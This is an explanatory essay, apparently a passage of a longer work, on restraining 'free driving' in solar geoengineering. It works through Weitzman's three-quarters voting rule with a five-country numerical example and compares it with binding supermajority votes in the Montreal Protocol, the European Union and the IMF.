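# Restraining free driving in solar geoengineering: voting rules, compensation and agreements among a few states

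## How free driving arises and what a remedy must achieve

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting a little sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. It would not remove greenhouse gases from the air, and nobody has yet done it on a scale large enough to affect the climate. It is politically difficult because it may cost so little that one country could cool the whole planet alone. The country that wants the most cooling could then impose its choice on all the others. Economists and legal scholars have proposed preventing this with a supermajority vote, payments to that country, compensation or insurance for regions that suffer harm, and agreements among the few states able to act.

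The best-known method is to spray reflective particles, usually sulfates, into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Large volcanic eruptions do the same naturally. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, put the cooling after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo at about 0.5 °C over the following year or two. The particles spread evenly around the globe from east to west and drift towards the poles, so no choice of injection site can confine the effects to one region, as Ocean Visions' *State of Approach* notes. Sulfur particles also fall out within about two years. Spraying must therefore continue for as long as the warming it offsets, as the University of Chicago's climate engineering initiative (CSEi) points out in *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* (2026). Scientists understand the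 effect on average temperature reasonably well but know much less about what would happen to rainfall, monsoons and farming in particular places. Talati (2025) warns in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that some areas could see relief while others face new risks.

### From free riding to free driving

Cutting emissions is the usual example of a public good that countries provide too little of. A country pays the whole cost of its cuts but shares the benefit with everyone, so each government has a reason to let others go first. Economists call this free riding.

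Stratospheric particles reverse the problem, because one country could afford to deploy them alone. Weitzman cited a rough figure of eight billion dollars a year for offsetting the warming projected for this century. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) puts a large programme higher, in the tens of billions of dollars a year, which is still well within the budget of a major economy. These direct costs cover getting the material into the stratosphere, but not any harm that the cooling does. A government facing failing harvests or a flooding coast would hardly wait for others to share a bill of that size.

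Low cost can do damage only if countries want different temperatures, which they probably do. Each has an ideal level of cooling, the amount it would choose if it alone decided, and any more makes it worse off. Weitzman coined the word "gob" for something that is good for some people and bad for others, depending on how much of it there is.

Suppose any country may add cooling whenever it likes. The least eager country would stop at its own ideal level, but keener countries would each add more until the keenest had what it wanted. The other countries could not undo this, because Weitzman assumes that counter-geoengineering, action by one country to cancel the cooling produced by another, is too difficult to matter. The world therefore gets the highest of all the ideal levels, and the country that sets it is the free driver. Free driving is the resulting excess of cooling over the efficient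 level, the amount that minimises the total losses of all countries. Weitzman and the economist Gernot Wagner had introduced the term in an essay for *Foreign Policy*, which Wagner described on a blog of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF).

Free driving requires wide disagreement about the ideal level of deployment as well as low cost. In *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering*, Heyen and Tavoni (2024) review a two-country model in which deployment is costly and the gap between the countries' ideal levels can vary. When the gap is small, or deployment is expensive enough, free riding returns: both countries deploy, but each relies on the other and the total is too small. The severity of free driving would therefore depend partly on how far apart governments' preferred levels are, which nobody knows yet.

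### Five countries and one climate

A small invented example shows the size of the problem. Its penalties follow Weitzman, who suggested treating a degree too much as three times as bad as a degree too little.

Five countries of equal population, A to E, have ideal levels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5 °C of cooling. Each degree above its ideal level costs a country 0.75, and each degree below costs it 0.25. The units are arbitrary, and the cooling itself is free. If anyone may act, E sets 1.5 °C. Country A then has 1.3 °C more than it wants and loses 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975. The same sum for every country, at three levels of cooling, gives:

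| Country | Ideal level (°C) | Loss with no cooling | Loss at 0.4 °C | Loss at 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.975 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.825 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.675 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.525 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | **0.875** | **0.575** | **3.000** |

The efficient level of cooling is 0.4 °C. As cooling rises from 0.2 °C to 0.4 °C, Country A has too much and loses 0.75 per degree, but the other four countries each gain 0.25 per degree, or 1.0 together, so the total benefit increases. Past 0.4 °C, A and B together lose 1.5 per degree while the remaining three gain only 0.75, so further cooling reduces the total benefit.

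Free driving in this example is the gap between 1.5 and 0.4 °C, and it multiplies the summed loss by about five. A complete ban on cooling would be much better, reducing the loss to 0.875, but it would also prevent some cooling that every country wants, since even A, the least eager, prefers 0.2 °C to none. A good remedy has to restrain E without stopping all cooling.

The efficient level depends on the three-to-one penalty. It would be 0.6 °C if too much and too little were equally bad, and 0.8 °C if the penalties were reversed, but in all three cases it is far below the free-driving outcome of 1.5 °C. A remedy is worth more when the free driver is more extreme. If E wanted 3 °C, the efficient level would still be 0.4 °C, but the free-driving outcome would double and the summed loss would rise from 3.0 to 7.5.

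The example adopts a large simplification from Weitzman, that every country suffers equally from a degree too much, which he called a very strong assumption. In reality, a failed monsoon in one country and a cool summer in another would not cause equal losses.

### Would any state act alone?

Some scholars doubt that a free driver would ever appear. Joshua Horton summarizes the argument in *Unilateral Deployment*, an article on SRM360, an information site about sunlight reflection. The benefits of cooling would be uncertain, take years to arrive and be shared with the whole world. The deploying state alone would immediately face sanctions, diplomatic isolation or even military strikes. A rational government would therefore probably look for partners first.

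Horton, Wake Smith and David Keith later worked out which states could cool the planet by 1 °C by the middle of the century. This would take a fleet of a hundred or more specialised aircraft, of a type that does not yet exist, and only about ten states have the aerospace industry to build one. Of these, Horton and colleagues argue, only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition. They take India as a test case. China could cut off the active ingredients that India's drug exports depend on, with little harm to itself, and might be able to disrupt the supply of Russian equipment and spare parts that India's armed forces rely on. Surprise would not help much either. Smith (2024) advises planners to assume roughly two decades between a funded decision to launch and the target cooling, which gives opponents a long time to respond. The newest statement of the doubt, the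 Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), also reports a finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the global temperature.

The free driver also has less power in models where opponents can respond. In *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022), countries that dislike the cooling use warming agents or sanctions, and the global temperature ends up only slightly lower than before. Parker (2018) went further in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, finding that a credible threat of counter-geoengineering would amount to a veto.

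These arguments are fairly persuasive about India or Brazil, but they are a weaker reason to stop worrying because they do not cover the United States and China, which nobody else can easily restrain. Horton and colleagues themselves think it impossible to know how a dispute between the two over deployment would end, and they warn that it could feed a wider and violent conflict. In a 2021 National Intelligence Estimate quoted by The Wire China (2022), US intelligence agencies also saw an "increasing chance" of countries testing and deploying the technology unilaterally. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, sees governments and firms increasingly pursuing it for strategic advantage.

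Free driving can also occur when no state deploys alone. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on climate risk and asset prices, models a vulnerable country whose threat to deploy is credible. Other countries may then coordinate a deployment before it acts, but the threat still determines how much cooling they have to supply. A club of eager states, which Horton considers more likely than a lone deployer, would do nearly as much harm. If D and E in the example act together and choose the midpoint of their ideal levels, they set 1.15 °C, and the summed loss is about 2.04, more than three times the loss at the efficient level.

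Retaliation is imprecise even where it works, because nothing in it steers the five countries towards a loss of 0.4. Fear of sanctions may keep E from cooling at all, which leaves them at a loss of 0.875, or it may fail to deter E and leave them at 3.0.

### Four tests for a remedy

No higher authority can compel governments to comply, so a remedy must give them reasons of their own to tell the truth, sign, keep their word and pay. The literature does not always separate these requirements. Economists often call a rule "incentive-compatible" if it gives everyone a reason to be truthful, even if it meets none of the other requirements. In the chapters that follow, a scheme is incentive-compatible only if it passes all four of the tests below.

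**Honesty.** The rule should be what economists call strategy-proof, meaning that no country can gain by misstating what it wants. Taking the average of the stated ideal levels fails this test. In the example, honest answers average 0.7 °C, but E can raise the average to exactly 1.5 °C by claiming to want 5.5 °C. Some models of coalitions, as Heyen and Tavoni report, assume that members adopt the average of their ideal levels, and so also assume that members state those levels honestly. The supermajority vote that Weitzman proposed passes the test.

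**Joining.** Each country whose consent is needed must do better inside the arrangement than outside it. A vote can pass the honesty test and still fail this one. If the five countries vote and settle on 0.4 °C, E loses 0.275, whereas outside the arrangement it sets 1.5 °C and loses nothing. E therefore has no reason to sign, and an agreement among the other four would leave out the only country that needs restraining.

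A remedy must secure compliance, meaning that a country that has joined does better by keeping the rules than by breaking them. If the other four countries pay E 0.3 on signature to accept 0.4 °C, E joins because the payment exceeds its loss of 0.275. Once paid, however, E does best to cool to 1.5 °C anyway, so the scheme does not secure compliance.

Paying in instalments, each due only after an inspection, would remove that temptation if inspectors could tell who sprayed what, but this is hard. Yahav and Spector (2026), in *From Particles to Policy*, describe telling actors' contributions apart once the particles have mixed as a recognised difficulty, and propose putting identifiable signatures into the particles. Both work for Stardust, a company that hopes to sell such particles to governments, so they have an interest in that solution. The difficulty is real all the same. Heyen and Tavoni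 describe a model of repeated dealings between two countries in which cooperation can hold if both are patient, but poor monitoring may undo it.

**Funding.** Each payer must gain enough from the arrangement to be willing to pay its share. It is not enough for total gains to exceed the total bill. Reducing the cooling from 1.5 to 0.4 °C saves A, B, C and D a combined 2.7. Suppose E insists on 2.0, payable in instalments after inspection, and the four agree to split the bill equally. E would keep to this deal, so the scheme passes the compliance test. But each payer owes 0.5, and the scheme fails on funding because D saves only 0.425 and would rather accept the extra cooling.

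A scheme can also raise enough money but fail to ensure honest reporting. If the four promise to compensate E for whatever loss it reports, E can claim an ideal level of 3 °C instead of 1.5 °C. Its reported loss at 0.4 °C is then 0.65 instead of 0.275. Split equally, this comes to about 0.16 for each of the four, well below what any of them saves, so all four would pay, and E would receive more than twice its actual loss.

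## Weitzman's three-quarters voting rule

Martin Weitzman proposed restraining free driving through a vote, without any payments. An assembly of all countries would choose one global level of cooling. Raising that level would take at least three quarters of the votes, while lowering it would take only one quarter. Weitzman first set out the idea in a 2012 working paper, and in the published article of 2015 he called it almost surely naïve. The proposal is of interest because of a theorem that the vote selects exactly the efficient level if countries differ only in how much cooling they want.

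### Two kinds of mistake

Weitzman started from an analogy with criminal trials. A court can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. Most people think the wrongful conviction is worse, so a good jury rule makes it harder to convict than to acquit. With geoengineering, the two possible mistakes are giving a country more cooling than it wants and giving it less. He thought too much would usually be worse because it is riskier.

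The model turns this into a formula. Let x be a country's ideal level of cooling and y the level that the world actually gets. Each citizen of that country then loses:

- λ(y − x) if there is too much cooling, so that y is above x
- (1 − λ)(x − y) if there is too little, so that y is below x

The weight λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. The five-country example used λ = 3/4, which gave penalties of 0.75 and 0.25 per degree. Plotted against y, the loss forms a V with one steep arm and one shallow arm, and its lowest point is at the country's ideal level.

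The total loss adds up the losses of all the world's citizens, so each country counts in proportion to its population. Every citizen has the same λ. Weitzman admitted that he had no strong foundation for this simplification, but he kept it because it gives a sharp result that others can build on.

The voting rule uses the same number, λ. A motion to raise cooling passes if at least a share λ of voters support it, and a motion to lower cooling passes if at least a share 1 − λ do. An increase needs two thirds of the votes if too much cooling is twice as bad as too little, three quarters if it is three times as bad, and four fifths if it is four times as bad. Weitzman said he picked three quarters somewhat arbitrarily, to have a definite case.

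### Why the vote finds the efficient level

A level is a voting equilibrium if it beats or ties with every other level in a pairwise vote under this rule. In Theorem 1 of his article, Weitzman proves that a level minimises the total loss if and only if it is a voting equilibrium, by showing that both properties are equivalent to the same condition.

Let F(y) be the share of the world's people whose ideal level is y or lower. Now raise cooling slightly above y. The share F(y) already had enough, and each of them loses λ per degree. The remaining share, 1 − F(y), wanted more, and each of them gains 1 − λ per degree. The average loss per person therefore changes, per degree, by

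λF(y) − (1 − λ)(1 − F(y)) = F(y) − (1 − λ)

When F(y) is below 1 − λ, this number is negative and more cooling reduces the loss, but when F(y) is above 1 − λ, more cooling increases it. Because F(y) never falls as y rises, the loss falls and then rises, with its minimum at one value of y or over one continuous range.

One complication is that F jumps at each country's ideal level, because all citizens of a country want the same thing. Let F⁻(y) be the share of people whose ideal level is strictly below y. The efficient level y* is then the one that satisfies

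F⁻(y*) ≤ 1 − λ ≤ F(y*)

Statisticians call such a point a quantile. If λ = 3/4 and the world's people stand in line from the lowest ideal level to the highest, the efficient level is the ideal level of the person a quarter of the way along.

The rest of the proof shows that the efficient level, y*, beats or ties with every alternative in a vote. Everyone whose ideal level is y* or lower prefers y* to any higher level. They make up F(y*) of the voters, which by the condition is at least 1 − λ, enough to bring cooling back down to y*. Everyone whose ideal level is y* or higher prefers y* to any lower level. Their share is 1 − F⁻(y*), which by the condition is at least λ, enough to raise cooling to y*. Conversely, at a voting equilibrium, no more than λ of voters can want a tiny step up and no more than 1 − λ a tiny step down, and these two limits together give the same condition.

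If too much and too little geoengineering are equally bad, λ is 1/2 and a change in either direction needs a simple majority. The efficient level is then the median person's ideal level. Economists have long known this special case as the median-voter theorem, which Weitzman extended to unequal penalties.

### The five countries vote

Each of the five countries, A to E, has 20% of the votes. Their ideal levels are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5 °C.

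| Motion | In favour | Share of votes | Share needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise from 0.2 to 0.4 °C | B, C, D, E | 80% | 75% | Passes |
| Raise from 0.4 to 0.6 °C | C, D, E | 60% | 75% | Fails |
| Lower from 0.4 to 0.2 °C | A | 20% | 25% | Fails |
| Lower from 1.5 to 0.4 °C | A, B, C, D | 80% | 25% | Passes |

The assembly settles at 0.4 °C, the efficient level, and the summed loss is 0.575 instead of the 3.0 that free driving causes. Any threshold for an increase above 60% and below 80% gives the same outcome, as long as the threshold for a decrease changes to match.

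Voting can also reach 0.4 °C indirectly. If there is no cooling yet and E proposes going straight to 0.5 °C, country B would accept this overshoot because it loses 0.075 at 0.5 °C but 0.1 with no cooling. The motion therefore passes with 80%. A and B can then lower cooling to 0.4 °C with their combined 40%, but only if every member may propose a motion. If E and its allies controlled the agenda, cooling would stay at 0.5 °C.

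### Why exaggeration does not pay

E could raise an average by exaggerating, but under the quantile rule it could claim to want 10 °C without changing the result, because it would still be last in the line and the person a quarter of the way along would still be a citizen of B.

Country C also wants more cooling than it gets. It can change the result only by claiming to want less than 0.4 °C. If it claims 0.3 °C, it moves ahead of B in the line and the result falls to 0.3 °C, which raises C's loss from 0.05 to 0.075. Country A wants less cooling than it gets, but it is already first in the line, so claiming zero would not change the result. B gets the level it wants and has no reason to lie. In general, a country can change the result only by claiming an ideal level on the other side of it, which moves the result further from the level the country really wants.

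In a technical note, Weitzman identifies his rule as one of the "positional dictator" mechanisms that the economist Hervé Moulin described in 1991. In these mechanisms, whichever country occupies a fixed position in the line determines the outcome. They are strategy-proof for groups as well as for single countries, meaning that no group can coordinate false claims so that every member gains.

Side deals can undo this protection for groups. A could offer C 0.05 to vote with it for a cut from 0.4 to 0.3 °C. The two hold 40% of the votes, so the cut passes. C loses 0.025 from the cut and A gains 0.075, so each is 0.025 better off after the payment. The other three countries lose more than A and C together gain, and the summed loss rises to 0.6. Such a deal is cheap because a decrease needs few votes. C, D and E could try to buy B's vote for an increase to 0.6 °C, but compensating B would cost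 0.15, their entire combined gain.

The deals need not involve cash. A climate assembly would vote many times over decades, so a delegate could support a neighbour's motion this year in return for support later. In *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions*, Macé and Treibich (2023) study committees that vote repeatedly and find that equilibria may involve such implicit vote trading, which cannot happen in a single vote. When delegates trade votes, a delegate's vote no longer reliably shows what the country wants.

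The result also depends on there being only one number to choose. In *Governance of the Deployment of Solar Geoengineering* (2018), a volume of short briefs from the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, David Keith and Peter Irvine point out that operators could make the particle layer thicker at high latitudes or in one hemisphere. They add that returning average rainfall to its pre-industrial level would mean offsetting only about two thirds of the heating from greenhouse gases, which would leave the world warmer than it was then. A country worried about drought and a country worried about heat may therefore disagree about more than the amount. If delegates vote on two numbers at once, they can no longer be lined up by the amount they prefer, and majorities can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. Weitzman acknowledged that his theorem is subject to all the familiar caveats of the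 median-voter theorem.

### A world climate assembly

Weitzman imagined a permanent body built around something like a legislature, with an executive arm to carry out its decisions and penalise countries that disobeyed them, and a judicial arm to settle disputes. In his brief for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, he called the legislature the World Climate Assembly. Its delegates would set the amount of sulfur dioxide put into the stratosphere each year, perhaps starting from zero. He compared the high voting threshold for an increase to the rule that three quarters of US states must approve a constitutional amendment.

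Governments would agree on λ at a founding convention, well before anyone was ready to deploy. Once a country knows it wants a lot of cooling, it will argue for a low threshold. Weitzman hoped that governments at an early convention would be behind a "veil of ignorance", unable to tell which side of later votes they would be on.

He suggested giving each country votes in proportion to its population. In 2026 the world has about 8.3 billion people, so a quarter of the votes stands for nearly 2.1 billion of them. That share is enough to force a decrease, and anything above it is enough to block an increase. On rounded population figures, some possible alliances come out as follows:

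| Countries voting together | Approximate share of votes | Enough to force a decrease or block an increase? |
|---|---|---|
| India alone | 18% | No |
| China alone | 17% | No |
| India and China | 35% | Yes |
| India, United States, Indonesia | 25.5% | Yes, barely |
| China, United States, Indonesia | 24.7% | No, barely |
| United States, European Union, Japan | 11% | No |

No single country has a veto, but India and China together could limit cooling even if every other country wanted more. Without either of their votes, the ten or eleven next most populous countries would all have to vote together to do the same. Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear policy, warned in his brief for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements that giving every country a veto can paralyse decisions, so he would probably approve of the lack of vetoes here.

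The distribution of votes seems poorly matched to the distribution of power. The United States would have about 4% of the votes, although Horton and colleagues think it is one of only two states that could deploy against strong opposition. Giving each of the 193 members of the United Nations one vote would also have odd results, because 49 states could force a decrease, and the 49 smallest contain fewer than 1% of the world's people.

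Weitzman could treat a country's vote as a single block because he assumed that all its citizens want the same amount of cooling, but in practice they will disagree. If 55% of Indians wanted less cooling and their government voted accordingly, it would cast 18% of the world's votes on behalf of about 10% of the world's people, and the assembly would no longer find the true quantile of people's preferences.

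### Why would the eager country sign?

The rule passes the honesty test, apart from side deals, and passes the funding test because it requires no payments. It fails the joining test because E loses 0.275 if it joins and nothing if it stays out.

Weitzman raised this objection himself and wrote, "I do not have a good answer to this question". He replied by asking what the alternatives were and what theory supported them. He assumes that the threat of free driving is frightening enough to make countries join. He did offer one modest argument, that a voting treaty might be slightly easier to reach than an agreement on emissions because cooling costs so little. Before countries can agree on a total cut in emissions, they have to agree on how to divide the cost, and that dispute has wrecked many negotiations. With cooling, there is little cost to divide. This is a fair point about the other four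 countries, but it gives E no reason to sign.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, wrote in a brief for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements that it is "most implausible" for all sovereign states to join and to accept the decision of a qualified majority. He expected the states most likely to deploy to stay out of any highly restrictive treaty. In the same volume, the lawyer Daniel Bodansky thought that large, powerful states would refuse to ask for international permission because they would want to remain free to act alone. Barrett was more hopeful about a looser treaty with basic rules on when and how to deploy, since every state would like the others restrained.

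The veil of ignorance may be more helpful than these critics allow. Suppose that a country signs before it knows which of the five positions it will occupy, and thinks each equally likely. Its expected loss is 0.6 under free driving and 0.115 under the vote, so it should sign. The vote reduces the loss of the other four countries by 0.675 on average and increases E's loss by 0.275, so even a country that suspects it will be E, the eager one, should refuse only if it puts the chance above about 71%.

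The case for an early treaty is therefore fairly strong, but two difficulties remain. One is that research may reveal which countries are likely to be free drivers before negotiations begin. In a 2024 scoping study, the Salata Institute recommended a project to find out how much cooling a representative set of countries would want. The assembly would need this information, but a government that learns it is the likely free driver becomes harder to sign up.

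The other difficulty is compliance. Once the veil of ignorance lifts, E loses 0.275 for as long as it obeys. The executive's penalties would have to exceed that loss, and the other members would have to be willing to impose them, possibly on a great power. Weitzman assumed such penalties but did not explain how they would be enforced. He conceded that there are very few precedents for binding international votes, though some treaties already bind states this way.

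### Models in which others can push back

E loses nothing by staying outside the treaty partly because Weitzman's game ignores sanctions and counter-geoengineering, an omission that *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* criticises. If opponents can use either one, a free driver can no longer count on avoiding losses.

Ansink and Weikard (2025), in *Agreeing on public goods or bads*, worked out how far this helps. They kept Weitzman's gob but let each country push the level up or down, at a cost that rises with the square of its effort. In their simplest case, one country wants a level of +1 and another wants −1. Each spends 0.5 to push with a force of 1 in its own direction, but the efforts cancel and the level stays at zero. An agreement to stop pushing leaves the level unchanged and saves both countries the expense. With more countries, and with transfers among members,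 the wish to avoid such a wasteful contest keeps the agreement that includes everyone stable, unless the countries are almost identical.

The result is encouraging about whether states would join an agreement, but it gives little support to Weitzman's assembly. Members of the modelled agreement choose the level of cooling that maximises their joint benefit and compensate one another, rather than voting. The model also assumes that cooling is as easy to cancel as to produce, whereas Weitzman thought counter-geoengineering would be difficult.

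Another extension, by Heyen and Lehtomaa (2021), is closer to voting. As Heyen and Tavoni describe it, three countries form and leave coalitions over time, and only a majority can deploy. The two countries that want the least cooling may accept temporary losses so that they can later form a majority that excludes the free driver. Far-sighted countries can thus restrain a free driver without paying it, provided that a country in the minority really cannot deploy. The joining test puts a similar condition in doubt.

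### Wrong weights and unequal needs

A treaty based on λ = 3/4 treats too much cooling as three times as bad as too little. Richard Zeckhauser and Gernot Wagner reject this weighting. In their brief for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, they argue that people weigh harm from acting more heavily than harm from failing to act mainly because acting attracts more blame. They compare the choice with that of a cancer patient, who they say should take an experimental treatment that adds four percentage points to the risk of dying from the treatment itself if it improves long-run survival by six points. They want the two errors to count equally, which would make λ 1/2 and require only a simple majority.

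This disagreement makes little difference in the five-country example. If the two errors are equally bad, with a penalty of 0.5 per degree in either direction, the best level is 0.6 °C, where the summed loss is 0.85. The three-quarters rule selects 0.4 °C, where the loss is 0.95. Free driving leads to a loss of 2.0, so the rule still removes most of the avoidable harm.

A larger misjudgement is more serious. Weitzman noted that his reasoning could be reversed in some scenarios, presumably including catastrophic warming. Suppose that too little cooling is three times as bad as too much. The three-quarters rule still holds the world at 0.4 °C, and the summed loss is 1.325, compared with 1.0 under free driving. A cautious rule can therefore do more damage than free driving when too little cooling is the worse error, and a λ fixed decades in advance would be hard to correct.

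The efficient level also depends on the shape of the loss. Many later models, including Bakalova and Belaia (2023), which Heyen and Tavoni review, make the loss grow with the square of the distance from the ideal level, so the second degree of error adds more loss than the first. If squared errors count equally in both directions, the efficient level is the average of the ideal levels, 0.7 °C in the example, rather than a quantile, and a fixed voting threshold will not reliably produce it. The summed loss is 1.0 at that average, 1.45 under the three-quarters vote and 4.2 under free driving. Weitzman hoped that his theorem would hold roughly outside its assumptions, and in this case it does, since the vote removes about 86% of the avoidable loss.

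The vote does much worse when one country's need is far stronger than the others'. Suppose E faces deadly heat and loses 2.5 for each degree of missing cooling, ten times as much as before, while the other four countries are unchanged. The efficient level rises to 0.8 °C, because up to that point E's gain outweighs the losses of the countries that already have too much cooling. But E still has only one vote in five and is still the country that prefers the most cooling, so the assembly stays at 0.4 °C.

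| Level of cooling | Summed loss if E's need is ten times stronger |
|---|---|
| 0.4 °C (the vote) | 3.05 |
| 0.8 °C (efficient) | 2.65 |
| 1.5 °C (free driving) | 3.00 |

Here the vote is slightly worse than having no rule at all. It fails because the rule ignores how strongly each country feels. That stops E from gaining by exaggerating, but it also means E's vote carries no extra weight when its need is real. This is a serious weakness for solar geoengineering in particular, because the country most tempted to act alone may well be the one in the worst danger.

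Payment mechanisms can reveal how strongly a country feels by making it pay for influence, but they require transfers. Gersbach and Tejada (2024), in *Semi-flexible majority rules for public good provision*, try to learn this through voting alone. Voters go through several rounds in two stages, and the share of votes needed changes with the amount of the good proposed. According to the working-paper version, this reveals voters' private information and reaches the best total outcome if each voter values the good either highly or little. Countries' needs for cooling would vary far more than that. There is also some reason to tolerate a voting rule that ignores how strongly countries feel, since Drexl and Kleiner find, in a model of collective decisions, that majority voting does best for total welfare within a class of plausible rules.

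### A quarter of the votes could stop the cooling

Weitzman made decreases in cooling easy to adopt because he thought they were safe. His brief for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements described them as a move towards the known and less risky strategy. This holds for the first small deployment, but not after decades of cooling during which greenhouse gases have kept building up.

Reflecting sunlight only masks the warming from greenhouse gases, as the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) stresses, and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If spraying stops, the masked warming returns over about a decade. According to SRM360's *What is termination shock*, it could return at several times the rate of warming from climate change alone. Farms, cities and wildlife would have much less time to adapt than if nobody had cooled the planet.

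In Weitzman's model, a country's loss depends on the current level of cooling and not on how quickly the world reached it, so an abrupt stop causes no more loss than a gradual one. An abrupt stop could happen among the five countries. Suppose they have held cooling at 0.4 °C for years, until B suffers a run of bad harvests, blames the cooling and decides it wants only 0.1 °C. A proposes ending the programme. Both A and B prefer no cooling to 0.4 °C, and their combined 40% is well above the 25% they need.

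The new efficient level is 0.2 °C, not zero, and a second motion to return to 0.2 °C would pass with 80% support. Dropping to zero first does no harm in the model, but in reality the second vote would have to come quickly, because SRM360 reports that a restart avoids the rapid warming only if it happens within a few months.

Governments would have good reasons to prevent this. Countries A and B would suffer the sudden warming along with everyone else, and *The Geoengineering Put* notes that the incentive to prevent or reverse an interruption grows as the cooling masks more warming. Even so, the paper's main calculation assumes a 0.5% chance each year that cooling ends for good, or about 22% over fifty years. It finds geoengineering worthwhile at that level of risk, but says it may not be if a stop is much more likely and does heavy damage even at moderate levels of carbon. A standing right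 for a quarter of the votes to end the programme, which India and China could exercise together, would presumably make a stop more likely.

Requiring three quarters of the votes for a decrease as well would make a sudden stop much harder, but the theorem would no longer hold. In the original five-country example, no level of cooling from 0.4 to 0.8 °C could then be changed, since neither side could assemble 75% of the votes. The outcome would depend on the level at which cooling began, and eager countries would have a strong motive to start with a high level before the assembly first met.

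Limiting the speed of a decrease would do less damage to the rule. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) would require any system for spraying particles to be able to phase down gradually, over years to a decade, and also to shut down fast. A treaty could let countries with a quarter of the votes order a decrease and require the executive to carry it out on the slower schedule, except in emergencies such as unexpected damage to the ozone layer. The countries that voted for less cooling would have to put up with too much of it for some years longer, but the assembly would still reach the efficient level.

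## Binding supermajority votes that states already accept

Weitzman was right that binding international votes have few precedents. The best are in the Montreal Protocol on ozone, the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments in all three have promised to accept some decisions even if they vote against them. Weitzman's assembly would need the same promise from the free driver.

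### Cutting ozone-destroying chemicals faster

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals already listed through an "adjustment", which no national parliament has to ratify. They must try for consensus first. If that fails, two thirds of the parties present and voting can decide, provided they include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The decision then binds all parties, normally six months after they receive formal notice, under the clause reproduced in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

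More than a third of the votes can block an adjustment, and so can half of either the developed or the developing countries. About 50 of the 198 parties count as developed, so if everyone votes, about 25 developed countries, or about an eighth of the membership, can block one.

The double majority was a concession to poorer countries. At first the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave rich countries most of the power. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced that condition with the two separate majorities. The same meeting set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, which has since received more than four billion dollars. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within two years.

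One clause of the original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* comes close to Weitzman's idea of making restraint easier than expansion. It would have halved each party's consumption of the main chemicals unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Just over a third of the parties could therefore have secured this cut, much as a quarter of Weitzman's assembly could insist on less cooling. The clause never mattered because the parties agreed in 1990 to phase out the chemicals completely.

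The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so no government has yet had to obey one that it voted against. This includes the adjustments made in Copenhagen in 1992, which the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes as binding on all parties. The possibility of a vote may still have mattered, since a lone objector who expects to lose has a reason to bargain, but its influence is hard to distinguish from ordinary agreement.

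The majority's power is also narrow, because adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A government therefore knows roughly what the other states can demand of it.

A party may leave on one year's notice once it has spent four years under the first limits. It would gain little by leaving, because the remaining parties must ban trade in the controlled chemicals with any non-party that cannot show it meets the limits.

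### Being outvoted in the European Union

Ministers from the EU's 27 member states pass most laws in the Council by qualified majority. A law needs the support of at least 55% of the states, which means 15, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Thirteen states of any size can block a law, as can four or more states with over 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly 47% of the population but still need a fourth country to block a law.

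Several of the voting rules favour states that are reluctant to act. An abstention counts as a vote against, as the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* explains. When the Council acts without a proposal from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, EUR-Lex's *Article 238* (2016) raises the required share of states from 55% to 72%. A minority with at least 55% of what it needs to block a decision can also ask for a postponement and more talks, according to EU Monitor's *European Council decides by qualified majority*.

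Unlike the ozone treaty's parties, EU governments really do outvote one another. The hardest case came in September 2015, when the Council decided to move up to 120,000 asylum seekers out of Italy and Greece and share them among the other members. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Hungary and Slovakia sued and lost in 2017. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken the law by refusing to take part, but by then the scheme had expired, and Hungary and Poland had taken in nobody under it. (Poland had voted in favour, then changed its government.)

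The EU could not enforce the vote on an issue that the Hungarian and Polish governments treated as vital, even though it has a court whose rulings national judges apply and a common budget from which both countries received far more than they paid in. Weitzman's executive arm would have much weaker tools for penalising disobedient countries, which suggests that it would struggle to enforce votes too.

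Member states seem to have anticipated the problem. They kept unanimity for most foreign and defence policy, for taxation and for changes to the treaties. In return for accepting majority votes on other matters, they got a single market, and poorer members also got large transfers. A state can leave two years after giving notice, or sooner if it reaches a deal. Britain gave notice in 2017 and left in 2020, at considerable economic cost, partly because many of its voters objected to laws that other countries could pass without Britain's consent.

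### The IMF's 85% threshold

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble. Each member pays in a quota that roughly reflects the size of its economy, and a larger quota brings more votes. Everyday decisions need a simple majority, but changing quotas or expelling a member requires 85% of all votes. Changing the IMF's charter requires 85% of all votes and the approval of three fifths of the members. Any group with more than 15% of the votes can block these decisions, and the United States, with about 16.5%, can do so alone.

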